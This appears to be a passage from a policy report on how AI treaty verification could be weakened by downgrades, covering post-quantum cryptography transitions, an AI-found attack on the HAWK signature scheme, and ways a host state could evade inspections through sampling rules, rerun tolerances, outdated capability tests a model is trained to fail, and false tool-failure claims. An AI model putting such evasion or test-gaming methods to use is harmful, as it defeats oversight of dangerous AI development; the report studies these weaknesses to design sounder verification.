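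The new algorithms need more space. Slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST list the smallest ML-DSA signature at 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for 3072-bit RSA. Security chips may therefore need new firmware or a redesign. Moody and colleagues estimate that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from standard to full use.

Encryption is the more urgent problem because an adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it later. Under Mosca's theorem, if data must stay secret for *X* years, the migration takes *Y* years and a quantum computer that can break the encryption is *Z* years away, the migration must begin before *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z*. With *X* = 10, *Y* = 8 and *Z* = 15, it should have begun three years ago.

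Moody and colleagues allow the old signatures for logins and other live checks until a capable quantum computer becomes available, when operators must disable them. This assumes people will know when that happens. A state that built such a computer might keep it secret, and that state could be the host in a treaty.

### The sunset dates

NIST's draft plan retires algorithms in two stages. Users may keep using a "deprecated" algorithm if they accept some risk, but they may not use a "disallowed" one. In the table reproduced on the website *NIST's Roadmap*, the dates depend on key strength. Keys with 112 bits of security, such as 2048-bit RSA, are deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035. Stronger RSA and elliptic-curve keys are disallowed after 2035 without first being deprecated.

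Replying in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* to the announcement by Moody (2024), Mike Gardiner found it odd that a key could be acceptable a few months before NIST banned it. He suggested deprecating all such keys in 2030 or 2033. NIST had planned to disallow 112-bit keys at the start of 2031, but chose to deprecate them instead because users would be moving to post-quantum algorithms around then anyway. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a list of publications last updated in August 2026, still marks the transition plan as a draft.

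The US government set earlier dates for its most important systems in June 2026. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order, warns that adversaries may be collecting US data to decrypt later. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a guide on a consultant's website, sets out the deadlines in the order and related policies:

| Systems | Deadline |
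|---|---|
| High-priority civilian systems | New key establishment by the end of 2030, new signatures by the end of 2031 |
| Other civilian systems | Full migration by 2035 |
| Defence systems, unless otherwise noted | Support the new algorithms by the end of 2030, use them by the end of 2031 |
| National security systems | Only the new algorithms by 2030 for software signing and networking, by 2033 for most other products |

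Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026), an article by a company that sells cryptographic management tools, reports that Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and the US government now aim for an earlier date, 2029, after research suggested that a smaller quantum computer could break the old algorithms. The claim about the government doesn't match the deadlines above. The closest federal date is 2 January 2030, when agencies must support TLS 1.3, which can still run with the old algorithms. A company that meets its target for adopting new algorithms may also continue to accept the old ones.

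The US defence strategy commits to counting a migration as complete only when the vulnerable algorithms are gone from the whole path the data takes. It doesn't accept new encryption combined with old authentication.

### Accepting both kinds of signature

While old and new algorithms are both accepted, new encryption helps immediately, since each connection that uses ML-KEM is protected from later decryption by a quantum computer. But new signatures give an inspector almost no protection until it refuses the old ones. Suppose an inspector accepts chip attestations signed with either an elliptic-curve key or ML-DSA. A host with a quantum computer could calculate the chip maker's elliptic-curve private key from its public certificate and use it to vouch for chips that don't exist, even if genuine chips had switched to ML-DSA.

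The same attacker could defeat the downgrade protection in TLS 1.3, which relies on the server's signature over the handshake. If the client still accepts elliptic-curve certificates, the attacker can forge that signature too, and the protection fails as it did in Logjam.

Some equipment can't make the switch. Moody and colleagues point out that manufacturers sometimes can't update the code that checks software signatures once a device has left the factory. Such a device should require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if it may still be in use when quantum computers arrive. AMD's processors, for example, check firmware with start-up code that nobody can change. An AI chip built the same way, with an old signature algorithm, would eventually load firmware from anyone who could forge the maker's signature, and an inspector's only remedy would be to retire the chip.

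Hybrid modes combine an old algorithm with a new one. For key establishment, the two sides run both, join the two secrets end to end and derive the working key from the result, so an attacker has to recover both secrets. For signatures, the signer makes two signatures on the same message. The protection depends on the checker's rule:

| The inspector accepts a message with | A forger must break |
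|---|---|
| A valid old signature or a valid new one | Whichever is weaker |
| A valid old signature and a valid new one | Both |

An inspector who prefers two signatures but accepts one falls in the first row, because a forger can leave out the signature they can't forge.

Hybrids protect against a flaw in the new algorithm, but Moody and colleagues warn that they add complexity and usually require a second transition to remove the old half. US guidance calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". Their protection also ends when a quantum computer can break the old half. An inspector who wanted longer protection could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, which doesn't depend on lattices. The US rules for national security systems exclude SLH-DSA, so some governments would not easily accept that pairing.

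Websites can't yet drop old certificates without losing visitors, so an IETF proposal called PQC continuity would have browsers record which servers have upgraded. A server would promise to present post-quantum certificates for a set period. The browser would store the promise and, until it expired, reject any connection in which that server presented only an old certificate. A first visit would be unprotected because the browser would have no stored promise. An inspector could keep a similar record for each of a host's devices and refuse older evidence from any device that had upgraded. This would stop upgraded devices from reverting, but it would not affect a host that had never upgraded.

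### HAWK: a candidate that fell in eleven weeks

All these timetables assume that the new algorithms are sound. In the summer of 2026, researchers weakened one candidate. They also appeared to have broken the approved standards, but had not.

HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme competing to become an additional standard. On 14 May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the remaining candidates. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack. By Anthropic's account, finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the company's prices for model access. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

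HAWK starts with a simple lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation, as Leiden University (2026) explains. Its security depends on the difficulty of recognising the original shape. van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the disguised lattice could recover the key by solving a problem of at most half the size. Nobody knew how to find one, and they saw their work as supporting HAWK's revised security assumption. The attack by Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, supplies the missing symmetry:

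1. The attacker uses the public key to write down equations that the symmetry must satisfy. Their whole-number solutions form a second lattice with half as many dimensions, and the symmetry is one of its shortest vectors.
2. The attacker finds all the shortest vectors in this lattice. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, there are 258.
3. A simple test on odd and even numbers leaves two candidates, the symmetry and its negative. The method of van Gent and Pulles then recovers a working key.

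The hardest step in attacking HAWK-512 is now a search in 257 dimensions, whereas the best previous attack needed blocks of 452 dimensions. The estimated cost falls from 2^150 basic operations to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half, which is roughly right for the dimension of the search, but the estimated loss in bits of security is 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. Both versions remain impractical to attack, but Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server.

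According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of publication, and the HAWK team withdrew the scheme after about 17 hours. NIST now lists it as withdrawn. Anthropic had shared the attack with the team in June, so they had more than 17 hours to respond. HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to regain its security, which would have removed much of its appeal.

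The mathematics has independent support, but the claims about how little help the model needed come from the company that sells it. Van Gent, quoted by Leiden University, believes that only one modest step had been missing. *Summary of the HAWK attack* attributes the failure to a shortcut in the particular puzzles HAWK generates, and Straznickas and Weis found that their method doesn't transfer to Falcon, another lattice-based signature scheme. The attack therefore doesn't show that lattice cryptography in general is weak.

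### Simon's claim: a false alarm about the standards

Three days later, Simon (2026) made a claim that would have mattered far more. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, a preliminary draft dated 31 July, described a quantum algorithm that would efficiently solve the lattice problems on which ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely.

The dihedral coset problem is to find a secret number *d* from a supply of quantum states. Each state combines two entries, (0, *x*) and (1, *x* + *d*), where *x* is random and *x* + *d* wraps around at some number *N*. With *N* = 16 and *d* = 5, one state might combine (0, 3) with (1, 8) and the next (0, 12) with (1, 1). Measuring a state gives only one of its two entries, and that entry alone gives no information about *d*.

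Oded Regev had shown that an efficient solution would also solve important lattice problems. His method extracted *d* one bit at a time but left extra bits entangled with the answer. Erasing them meant finding which numbers in a long list add up to a given total, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general. Simon claimed to have found a way to erase the bits without finding those numbers.

According to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026), the paper appeared publicly on 6 August. Nine days later, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) proved that the algorithm could not work. Regev's approach produces a set of measured numbers, and Simon's algorithm uses only about the leading third of each number's digits. Gupte and colleagues showed that these digits are too little to determine even the last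 bit of *d* noticeably better than by guessing, so a better proof can't fix the algorithm. They also published a version of their argument that a computer can check. By 17 August, Simon had rewritten one of his own proofs and was still evaluating the refutation.

### Acting on a break without acting on a rumour

HAWK's withdrawal shows that an algorithm can lose its place within months of passing expert review. SIKE, an earlier candidate for key establishment, is an even stronger example because researchers broke it completely in 2022, in about an hour on a laptop, eleven years after its designers proposed it. An agreement that could change algorithms only at a review conference every five years could not have replaced SIKE in time.

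Simon's claim shows the opposite danger, of abandoning an algorithm too soon. Keyfactor lists three earlier claims to have broken lattice cryptography or RSA, from 2016, 2021 and 2024, and other researchers found errors in each within weeks. An inspector that dropped ML-DSA on 6 August and went back to elliptic curves would have downgraded itself without gaining any protection from the claimed attack, which needed a quantum computer that could also break elliptic curves. A sensible precaution would have been to add a hash-based signature while experts checked the claim.

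The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because it recovered real keys. Nobody could test Simon's algorithm that way, so cryptographers had to check the proof. Checking an attack can take longer than finding it, even when the attack doesn't need a quantum computer. Anthropic's model took about a week to find an improved attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES, and two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. If AI systems produce many more such claims, inspectors may spend more time unsure whether an algorithm is safe.

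### The dispute over cryptographic agility

Both Housley's IETF guidance and NIST's recommend cryptographic agility in response to this uncertainty, and US policy now requires it. According to *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a federal system that can use only one algorithm doesn't comply.

WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol, does not negotiate algorithms. Each version has a single fixed set, and if one algorithm proves insecure, everyone has to install a new version. An attacker therefore has no list of options to edit, and the program has no rarely used code for old suites, where bugs like FREAK's tend to survive.

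Fixing the algorithms in each version makes attacks like Logjam impossible within a version, but the problem returns when the version changes. If some users can't upgrade immediately, others will run both versions for a while, and an attacker may be able to push them towards the old one. The fixed design is safest where one organisation controls all the equipment and can replace it on the same day, and a treaty between rival states is nearly the opposite case.

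HEQA's *AI and the Futility of Crypto Agility* argues that agility makes a transition less painful but doesn't eliminate it, because operators still have to test, certify and install the replacement. HEQA promotes quantum key distribution, a rival technology that the US defence strategy rejects as a route to quantum resistance, but it is right that these steps take time.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because being able to install a new algorithm is different from being free to choose one for each connection. Inspection equipment could support several algorithms while the inspector accepted only one complete mode at a time. It would then have WireGuard's protection against downgrade in normal use and could still change algorithms without new hardware. The transition period when both modes overlap would still be dangerous, so it would need a fixed end date.

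### How stored evidence ages

A date for retiring an algorithm from live connections leaves open how to treat old evidence signed with it. NIST's advice that authentication can wait applies to a signature that someone checks only once, at the time of signing. An inspector may check a 2027 attestation in 2036, when a quantum computer might be able to produce a perfect forgery dated 2027.

Hash commitments are safer from quantum computers, but mathematicians could still find a flaw in the hash function. In the easier attack, a host prepares two records with the same hash. This threatens new commitments but not one that the host made honestly years earlier. If the function becomes so weak that the host can find another record to match a given hash, the host can substitute a different training record under the old commitment.

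The IETF standard RFC 4998 deals with both problems by renewing timestamps. A timestamp is a signed statement from an independent authority that a certain hash existed at a certain time. The standard has two procedures:

- If the timestamp's signature algorithm is becoming weak, the archive obtains a new timestamp, with a stronger signature, that covers the old one.
- If the hash function is becoming weak, the archive hashes the original documents again with a stronger function, together with their earlier timestamps, and obtains a new timestamp for the result.

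Suppose an authority timestamps an attestation in 2027 with an elliptic-curve signature, and the archive renews it in 2030 with ML-DSA. If a quantum computer breaks elliptic curves in 2034, the inspector can still show that the attestation existed in 2030, before anyone could forge it. One timestamp can cover a very large archive because the standard combines the hashes in a tree like the one Turnkey used for its records.

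Renewing the hash is harder when the inspector has never seen the document, as with a private training record. One solution, inferred from the standard, is for the host to hash the same record with a new function while the old one is still safe, and give the inspector the second hash. When the host later reveals the record, the record has to match both hashes. If the host had hashed a different record the second time, it would have nothing that matched both, because it could not have found a different record that matched the first hash while the old function was safe. The inspector therefore doesn't need to see the record at renewal.

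Renewal protects archived evidence only if it happens before the algorithm is broken. A timestamp obtained after a break proves only that the evidence existed at a time when it could already have been forged. Renewal also does not help if the host could already cheat when it made the original commitment, because the host can renew both of the records it prepared. An archive therefore needs its own sunset dates, set before anyone expects the algorithms to fail.

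## Which parts of an AI agreement could be downgraded

Nuclear inspection and internet protocols have accumulated old versions over decades, but AI inspections between states have hardly begun. As of late November 2026, no AI agreement in force between states appears to have binding verification, so there are no cases of downgrade to study. The weak points of such an agreement must therefore be inferred, partly from proposals for AI and partly from other fields.

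### What governments have agreed so far

The closest candidate is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council member states. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that only the European Union had ratified it by September 2026, although the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had also signed. Once the convention is in force, a conference of its members will interpret the text and monitor how states apply it, but it will not act as a court or impose sanctions.

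In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which already differ slightly. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council refers to AI and to an exchange "in November 2026". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would not give either country the right to inspect the other.

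Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

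Even Bessent's account varies, from "any military decisions" to "major military actions". Without an agreed text, a government could move from the broad reading to the narrow one and nobody could show that it had changed its position. Iran's return to the 1976 reporting rule was at least visible, because both versions of that rule were in writing.

### What the proposals say about updates

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes two ways to check what a data centre computes. One relies on confidential computing, a protected mode that some AI chips already offer. The other adds new devices to the network, which compute commitments to all the data passing through. In both cases, the host later reveals the committed data inside a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured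 together. Agreed tests run there without exposing either side's secrets.

Features built into AI chips and devices outside the chip could be updated at very different speeds. Harack and colleagues estimate that a new on-chip feature would take several years to reach a meaningful share of AI chips, whereas external devices might need only several months of focused work. They also expect post-quantum algorithms to replace today's cryptography, and they list gradual implementation and "learning and iteration" among their best practices. When discussing this replacement, they don't specify who would order it or when an inspector would stop accepting the old algorithms.

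Scher and Thiergart wrote their report on verification mechanisms for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. They expect that the rule itself may have to change. Their rule limits the computing power for a model's main training run as a proxy for risk, because AI safety is too poorly understood for a better rule. Later agreements may have to cover post-training (further training after the main run) or inference (running the finished model).

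One proposed mechanism, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one form of it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. According to Harack and colleagues, some of the rules would be in code running on the secure processor. This makes those rules easier to update, but whoever can authorise new code controls them. If the processor still accepted last year's authorised code, a host could return it to last year's rules. That risk is an inference from AMD's experience with signed firmware, and neither report describes a case of it.

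The fullest discussion of who decides is about ending an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training compute like the one in a draft treaty by Scher and others, and asks when the parties should raise the cap. Scher and others suggest waiting for "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. The parties could also appoint a council of experts, but governments might disagree with its judgement and see it as a limit on their sovereignty.

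Finke finds that how to weaken or end such an agreement has received little attention. He surveyed treaties including nuclear, biological and environmental ones, and none set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most instead cover withdrawal by a single state. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A host could therefore withdraw long before a new chip feature reached most of its machines, and the threat of withdrawal could influence every decision about upgrades.

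The Additional Protocol, Baker's example of an update, binds only the states that accept it. An AI agreement that copied this rule would let each host decide whether the stronger version applied to it.

### Chips and their exemptions

A host could reinstall flawed firmware on an AI chip or copy its attestation key, as researchers have done with server processors. A chip's generation is also a kind of version, and it changes more slowly than firmware. Harack and colleagues say that states will have to decide whether to regulate older AI chips and gaming GPUs as well as new AI chips. Exempting weaker hardware makes an agreement much easier to implement, but leaves a significant share of AI work ungoverned, at least at first.

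A host could exploit the exemption by keeping its old chips. Suppose it owns 100,000 new chips under inspection and 50,000 exempt ones that are half as fast. The exempt chips do as much work as 25,000 new ones, so a fifth of the host's computing power is outside the rules. The host could also argue, perhaps truthfully, that replacing the old chips would be wasteful.

An exemption for small data centres could become a loophole as distributed training improves. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run. If the parties exempted such sites while distributed training was still inefficient, any party that later benefited from the loophole could refuse to close it.

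Repairs are another opportunity for a downgrade. Harack and colleagues want inspectors to re-examine hardware after the host services it. Under an older procedure that required inspection only at installation, a host could report a faulty part and replace it with one that had outdated or altered firmware.

Newer chips can be harder to trust than older ones. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. An inspector might therefore have good reason to prefer a monitoring device built with older manufacturing methods. Kütt and Glaser chose a processor from the 1970s for much the same reason.

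### Commitments to training records

A commitment to a training record depends on a hash function, which can weaken with age. For extreme credibility, Harack and colleagues suggest hashing the same data with several functions in parallel. As with hybrid signatures, this makes the record harder to swap only if the inspector requires every hash to match.

Adding hash functions can, however, weaken secrecy. Harack and colleagues warn that some older functions could in theory let an inspector learn something about the data from the commitment. A record committed with several hashes is only as private as the leakiest of them allows. The inspector could therefore be the one who gains from an old version, and a host would have a legitimate reason to refuse it.

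The list of what a host must commit to can also become outdated. Suppose the first version of the rules covers the training data, the code and the finished model, and the second adds a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at the end of each segment of training. Under the first version, an inspector could check a late segment only by repeating all the training before it. A host that stayed on the first version could keep all its commitments and still make spot checks impractical.

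### Rerunning a sample of the training

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspector checks that the register is accurate, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours are left over to hide a violation. One way to check the register is to rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

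As an illustration, suppose that a training run has 10,000 equal segments and that the host has falsified 50 of them, declaring ordinary training while its chips were doing something else. The inspector picks 1,000 segments at random and reruns them, and a rerun always exposes a false segment. The inspector misses the violation only if all 50 false segments are among the 9,000 left unchecked, which has a probability of

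(9,000/10,000) × (8,999/9,999) × … × (8,951/9,951) ≈ 0.5%.

If an older rule requires only 100 checks, the first factor is 9,900/10,000, the last is 9,851/9,951, and the product, which is the host's chance of escaping detection, is about 60%. Under the new rule that chance is almost zero, although the inspector reruns each segment in the same way under both rules.

| Segments checked | Share of the training repeated | Chance of missing all 50 | Most false segments with a better than even chance of escaping |
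|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 60% | 68 |
| 300 | 3% | 22% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 6 |

Fifty segments are only 0.5% of the run, but for a run of 10^26 operations they would hide 5 × 10^23 operations of undeclared work. The host would also have a reasonable argument for keeping the old rule, because the new one requires repeating ten times as much computation in a facility that the parties have to build and secure together.

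The old rule is more likely to catch a host that cheats repeatedly. If the host falsified 50 segments in each of ten training runs, 100 checks per run would miss every falsified segment across all ten runs only about 0.6% of the time. The smaller sample is most dangerous when the host needs only one successful violation, for example to train a single forbidden model.

These figures also assume that the host can't predict which segments the inspector will choose. Harack and colleagues describe the right order, in which the host commits to many pieces of data and the inspector then picks a small fraction to examine. If an older procedure announced the sample in advance, the host could record those segments honestly and falsify the rest, and a larger sample would help very little.

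### Tolerance for numerical differences

A rerun often gives slightly different numbers from the original, even when the host is honest. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order can differ between chips, software versions or even two runs on the same chip.

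The inspector therefore has to accept results within some tolerance. If better software later makes reruns more exact, the parties can tighten the tolerance. A host could try to keep the looser one by claiming its equipment can't run the new software, or by training on an old type of chip to which the looser tolerance still applies.

The host gains room to change the model without failing a check. Each rerun starts from the host's own checkpoint, so the inspector compares one segment at a time and doesn't see small differences build up. Suppose the tolerance is one unit of change per segment. Rounding errors of about that size point in random directions and mostly cancel, so after 10,000 segments they typically add up to about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). A host that pushed the model in the same direction every time, perhaps by mixing in undeclared training data, could move it by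 nearly 10,000 units. Training can amplify or dampen such changes, so the real amounts could differ greatly. Without those effects, a tolerance ten times tighter would cut the possible hidden change by a factor of ten.

### How a fixed compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold can weaken even if every party obeys it and nobody interferes with its enforcement, because models need less compute to reach a given level of ability as developers find better algorithms and training data. Finke accepts that, for this reason, a cap on training compute would not stop AI development, even if the cap were below the amounts in common use. Scher and Thiergart call algorithmic progress a core difficulty for verification, and Harack and colleagues assume that this progress may be rapid.

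Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every *h* years. After *t* years, a model trained at a fixed cap *C* is as capable as one that would have needed

*C* × 2^(*t*/*h*)

operations with the methods available when the parties signed. The effect depends heavily on the halving time, for which the values below are only examples:

| Halving time | Effective increase after 5 years | After 10 years |
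|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 year | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| 8 months | about 180 times | about 33,000 times |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every year, then after ten years a cap of 10^25 operations would allow models that would originally have needed about 10^28. The inspector could verify every training run perfectly and find no violation. This resembles the proof systems whose code stayed the same while the mathematics behind their settings failed, except that here the problem is foreseeable.

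The parties would have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep the same limit on ability. Finke's relaxation conditions are for raising the cap, so the parties would need a separate power to lower it. If using that power required consensus, a party that wanted more capable models could get them by withholding its consent, without breaking any rule or proposing a weaker one.

The parties might also honestly disagree about how far to lower the cap. The developer with the most efficient algorithms knows best how much a given amount of computation can achieve, but it has commercial reasons to keep that secret and gains the most from an unchanged cap. A rival with less efficient methods might be just as self-interested and exaggerate algorithmic progress to force an upgrade, in this case a lower cap that would hold back the leader.

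### Outdated model tests

An agreement might also limit what models can do, regardless of their training compute, and would then depend on tests. Scher and Thiergart identify three main difficulties: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets safe, and making the tests effective. They expect basic technical tools for the first two soon, though existing chips may not be secure enough against attacks by a state. However, they say the science of evaluation is still in its early stages. The tests in an agreement would therefore probably need to be replaced often.

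A host benefits from keeping an old test if it has had time to study the questions. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping parts of each state's tests secret, because developers could otherwise find ways around them. Suppose the agreed limit is a score of 20% on a set of dangerous tasks, and the host has trained its model to fail the old tasks. The model might score 5% on the old set and 40% on a new set of equal difficulty. If the old set were still in force, the host could deploy the model legally.

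A host can also have good reason to refuse a new test, because secret test code might test for something other than dangerous abilities. Harack and colleagues want research on "meta-evaluations", which would show that a private test does what its owner claims and has no hidden purpose. Until these methods work, an inspector will find it hard to tell whether a host is refusing because it fears spying or because it fears the result.

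The method of identifying a model can be outdated too. An exact hash shows whether the tested model is identical to the deployed one, but changing a single number in the model produces a completely different hash. If the rules banned only models whose hashes were on a list, a host could make a trivial change and deploy what was effectively the same model. Harack and colleagues treat recognizing nearly identical models as a separate and very different problem. Once a reliable measure of similarity existed, an inspector would need to use it instead of the exact comparison to recognize such models.

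### When the host reports that the new tool doesn't work

A host can put pressure on all of these parts at once by reporting that a new inspection tool fails in its data centre. This is the treaty equivalent of the forced fallback that POODLE exploited. None of the AI proposals reports such a case, but they explain why the claim would be believable. Harack and colleagues describe AI hardware as increasingly varied and changing rapidly at all levels, and acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of installing monitoring devices in networks. They also note that AI chips often need maintenance or fail completely, so losing contact with a chip is not reliable evidence of tampering.

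Counting failures would not necessarily expose a dishonest host. Suppose a new tool has a 5% chance of failing in each data centre, independently of the others, and a host has 40 data centres. An honest host would then report at least one failure about 87% of the time, so a dishonest host that needs only one unmonitored site could falsely report one failure without looking unusual.

The danger depends on what happens after the report. If the agreement automatically restores the old tool, the host can choose the old version whenever it wants. In the sampling example, suppose the host falsely claims that the system for 1,000 reruns is incompatible with its equipment, and the inspector accepts such claims one time in ten, falling back to 100 reruns. The host then escapes detection with a probability of

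0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 0.5% ≈ 6.5%,

which is about thirteen times its chance if the inspector never fell back. This assumes that a rejected claim costs the host nothing, so that it loses nothing by trying.

Harack and colleagues think chip-based confidential computing and the network devices could run in parallel, with separate roots of trust. If the agreement required both, the host would have to make both fail before the inspector lost all its evidence. If it allowed either, the host could report a fault in the one it found harder to defeat and be checked only by the other.

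## Rules for changing versions during an AI agreement

If a host can get the old tool back by reporting that the new one doesn't work, the agreement needs to specify in advance what happens after such a report. It also needs rules for a tool that turns out to be broken and for a replacement that some party refuses. No AI agreement has such rules yet, so the rules below are inferences, drawn mainly from one procedure for updating a treaty's list of chemicals and another for distributing software.

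### How the Chemical Weapons Convention updates its list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. An annex lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals, which have few or no peaceful uses.

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a special conference, where a single vote against defeats it, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. *Article XV* provides a simpler procedure for technical and administrative changes to the annexes, including all changes to the list of chemicals. The list stayed the same from 1997 until after March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the list. Britain blamed Russia, which denied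 involvement.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of novichoks on 16 October 2018. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, follows the proposal through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections:

| Step | Time limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 (day 59) |
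| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 (day 90) |
| Any state may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 (day 175) |
| The conference of all members decides, if a state has objected | Next session | 27 November 2019 (day 407) |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification, unless members set another period | 7 June 2020 (day 600) |

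If nobody had objected, the Council's recommendation would have become final automatically, and the process would have taken about 360 days. The objection added eight months. It could not defeat the proposal, because the conference still had to decide, but the old list stayed in force until then.

Russia's objection was not pure obstruction, since Russia had also made its own five-part proposal. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), the Council rejected that proposal because members disagreed about whether the fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, so the proposal went to the conference too. Russia then dropped the fifth part, and members adopted both proposals by consensus. The adopted changes covered another novichok and two families of unrelated nerve agents that the first proposal had left out.

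Most of the delay in listing novichoks came before anyone proposed it. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but didn't try to list them, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. A state that secretly learned how to defeat an AI inspection tool could have similar reasons to keep quiet, and a treaty deadline wouldn't help until someone reported the problem.

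Using novichoks as weapons was illegal even before they were listed, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended to cause harm. The convention's list of chemicals only determines what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. An AI agreement could likewise ban certain training runs outright and treat its list of tools only as a means of checking. A host could then not claim that a run was legal because the current tools had missed it.

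### How software refuses an old list

The Update Framework is a design for delivering software updates securely. It builds on work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux programs for installing software. The design assumes that an attacker may control the server or the network, but not the computer that receives the update. An inspector's sealed device in a host's data centre would be in much the same position as that computer if it received its list of accepted tools through the host's network.

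The Update Framework's *Security* page describes three attacks that such a device would face:

- In a rollback attack, the host supplies an older list than the device has already seen. The device stores the version number of the latest list and refuses any lower number.
- In a freeze attack, the host keeps supplying the same list after the inspector has replaced it. Each list has an expiry date, after which the device rejects it and reports a problem.
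- In a mix-and-match attack, the host combines lists that were never current together, such as this year's approved firmware and last year's sampling rules. A separate signed file gives the current version number of every list, and the device checks them all against it.

Each list also needs signatures from a minimum number of different keys, so an attacker who steals fewer keys than that can't approve a list. Changing the top-level keys requires signatures from enough of the old holders and enough of the new ones. If the old rule required two signatures and the new one requires three, the change needs at least two from the old set and three from the new. Devices must accept these changes one at a time and in order, so a device that has been offline for years can still trace the current keys back to the ones it started with.

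In a treaty, this would prevent a new group from taking over the list without the previous group's approval. It would also let outgoing key holders block their successors. If that happened, inspectors would have to visit the devices and install new keys by hand, under a procedure the parties had agreed on beforehand.

An attacker who controls the connection can always block an update, and the device can at most detect the block. The Update Framework leaves the response to the operator. In a treaty, that would be for the parties to negotiate.

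### Who sets the version floor

The inspecting body should set the version floor, because a cheating host would want it as low as possible. A device using The Update Framework already enforces a minimum version stored in its own memory. Treaty bodies often have less freedom. For example, the OPCW's staff can evaluate a proposed chemical but can't add it to the list. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones. He recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI, as long as inspectors have the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want them closed. That authority could include raising the version floor, though he doesn't propose this.

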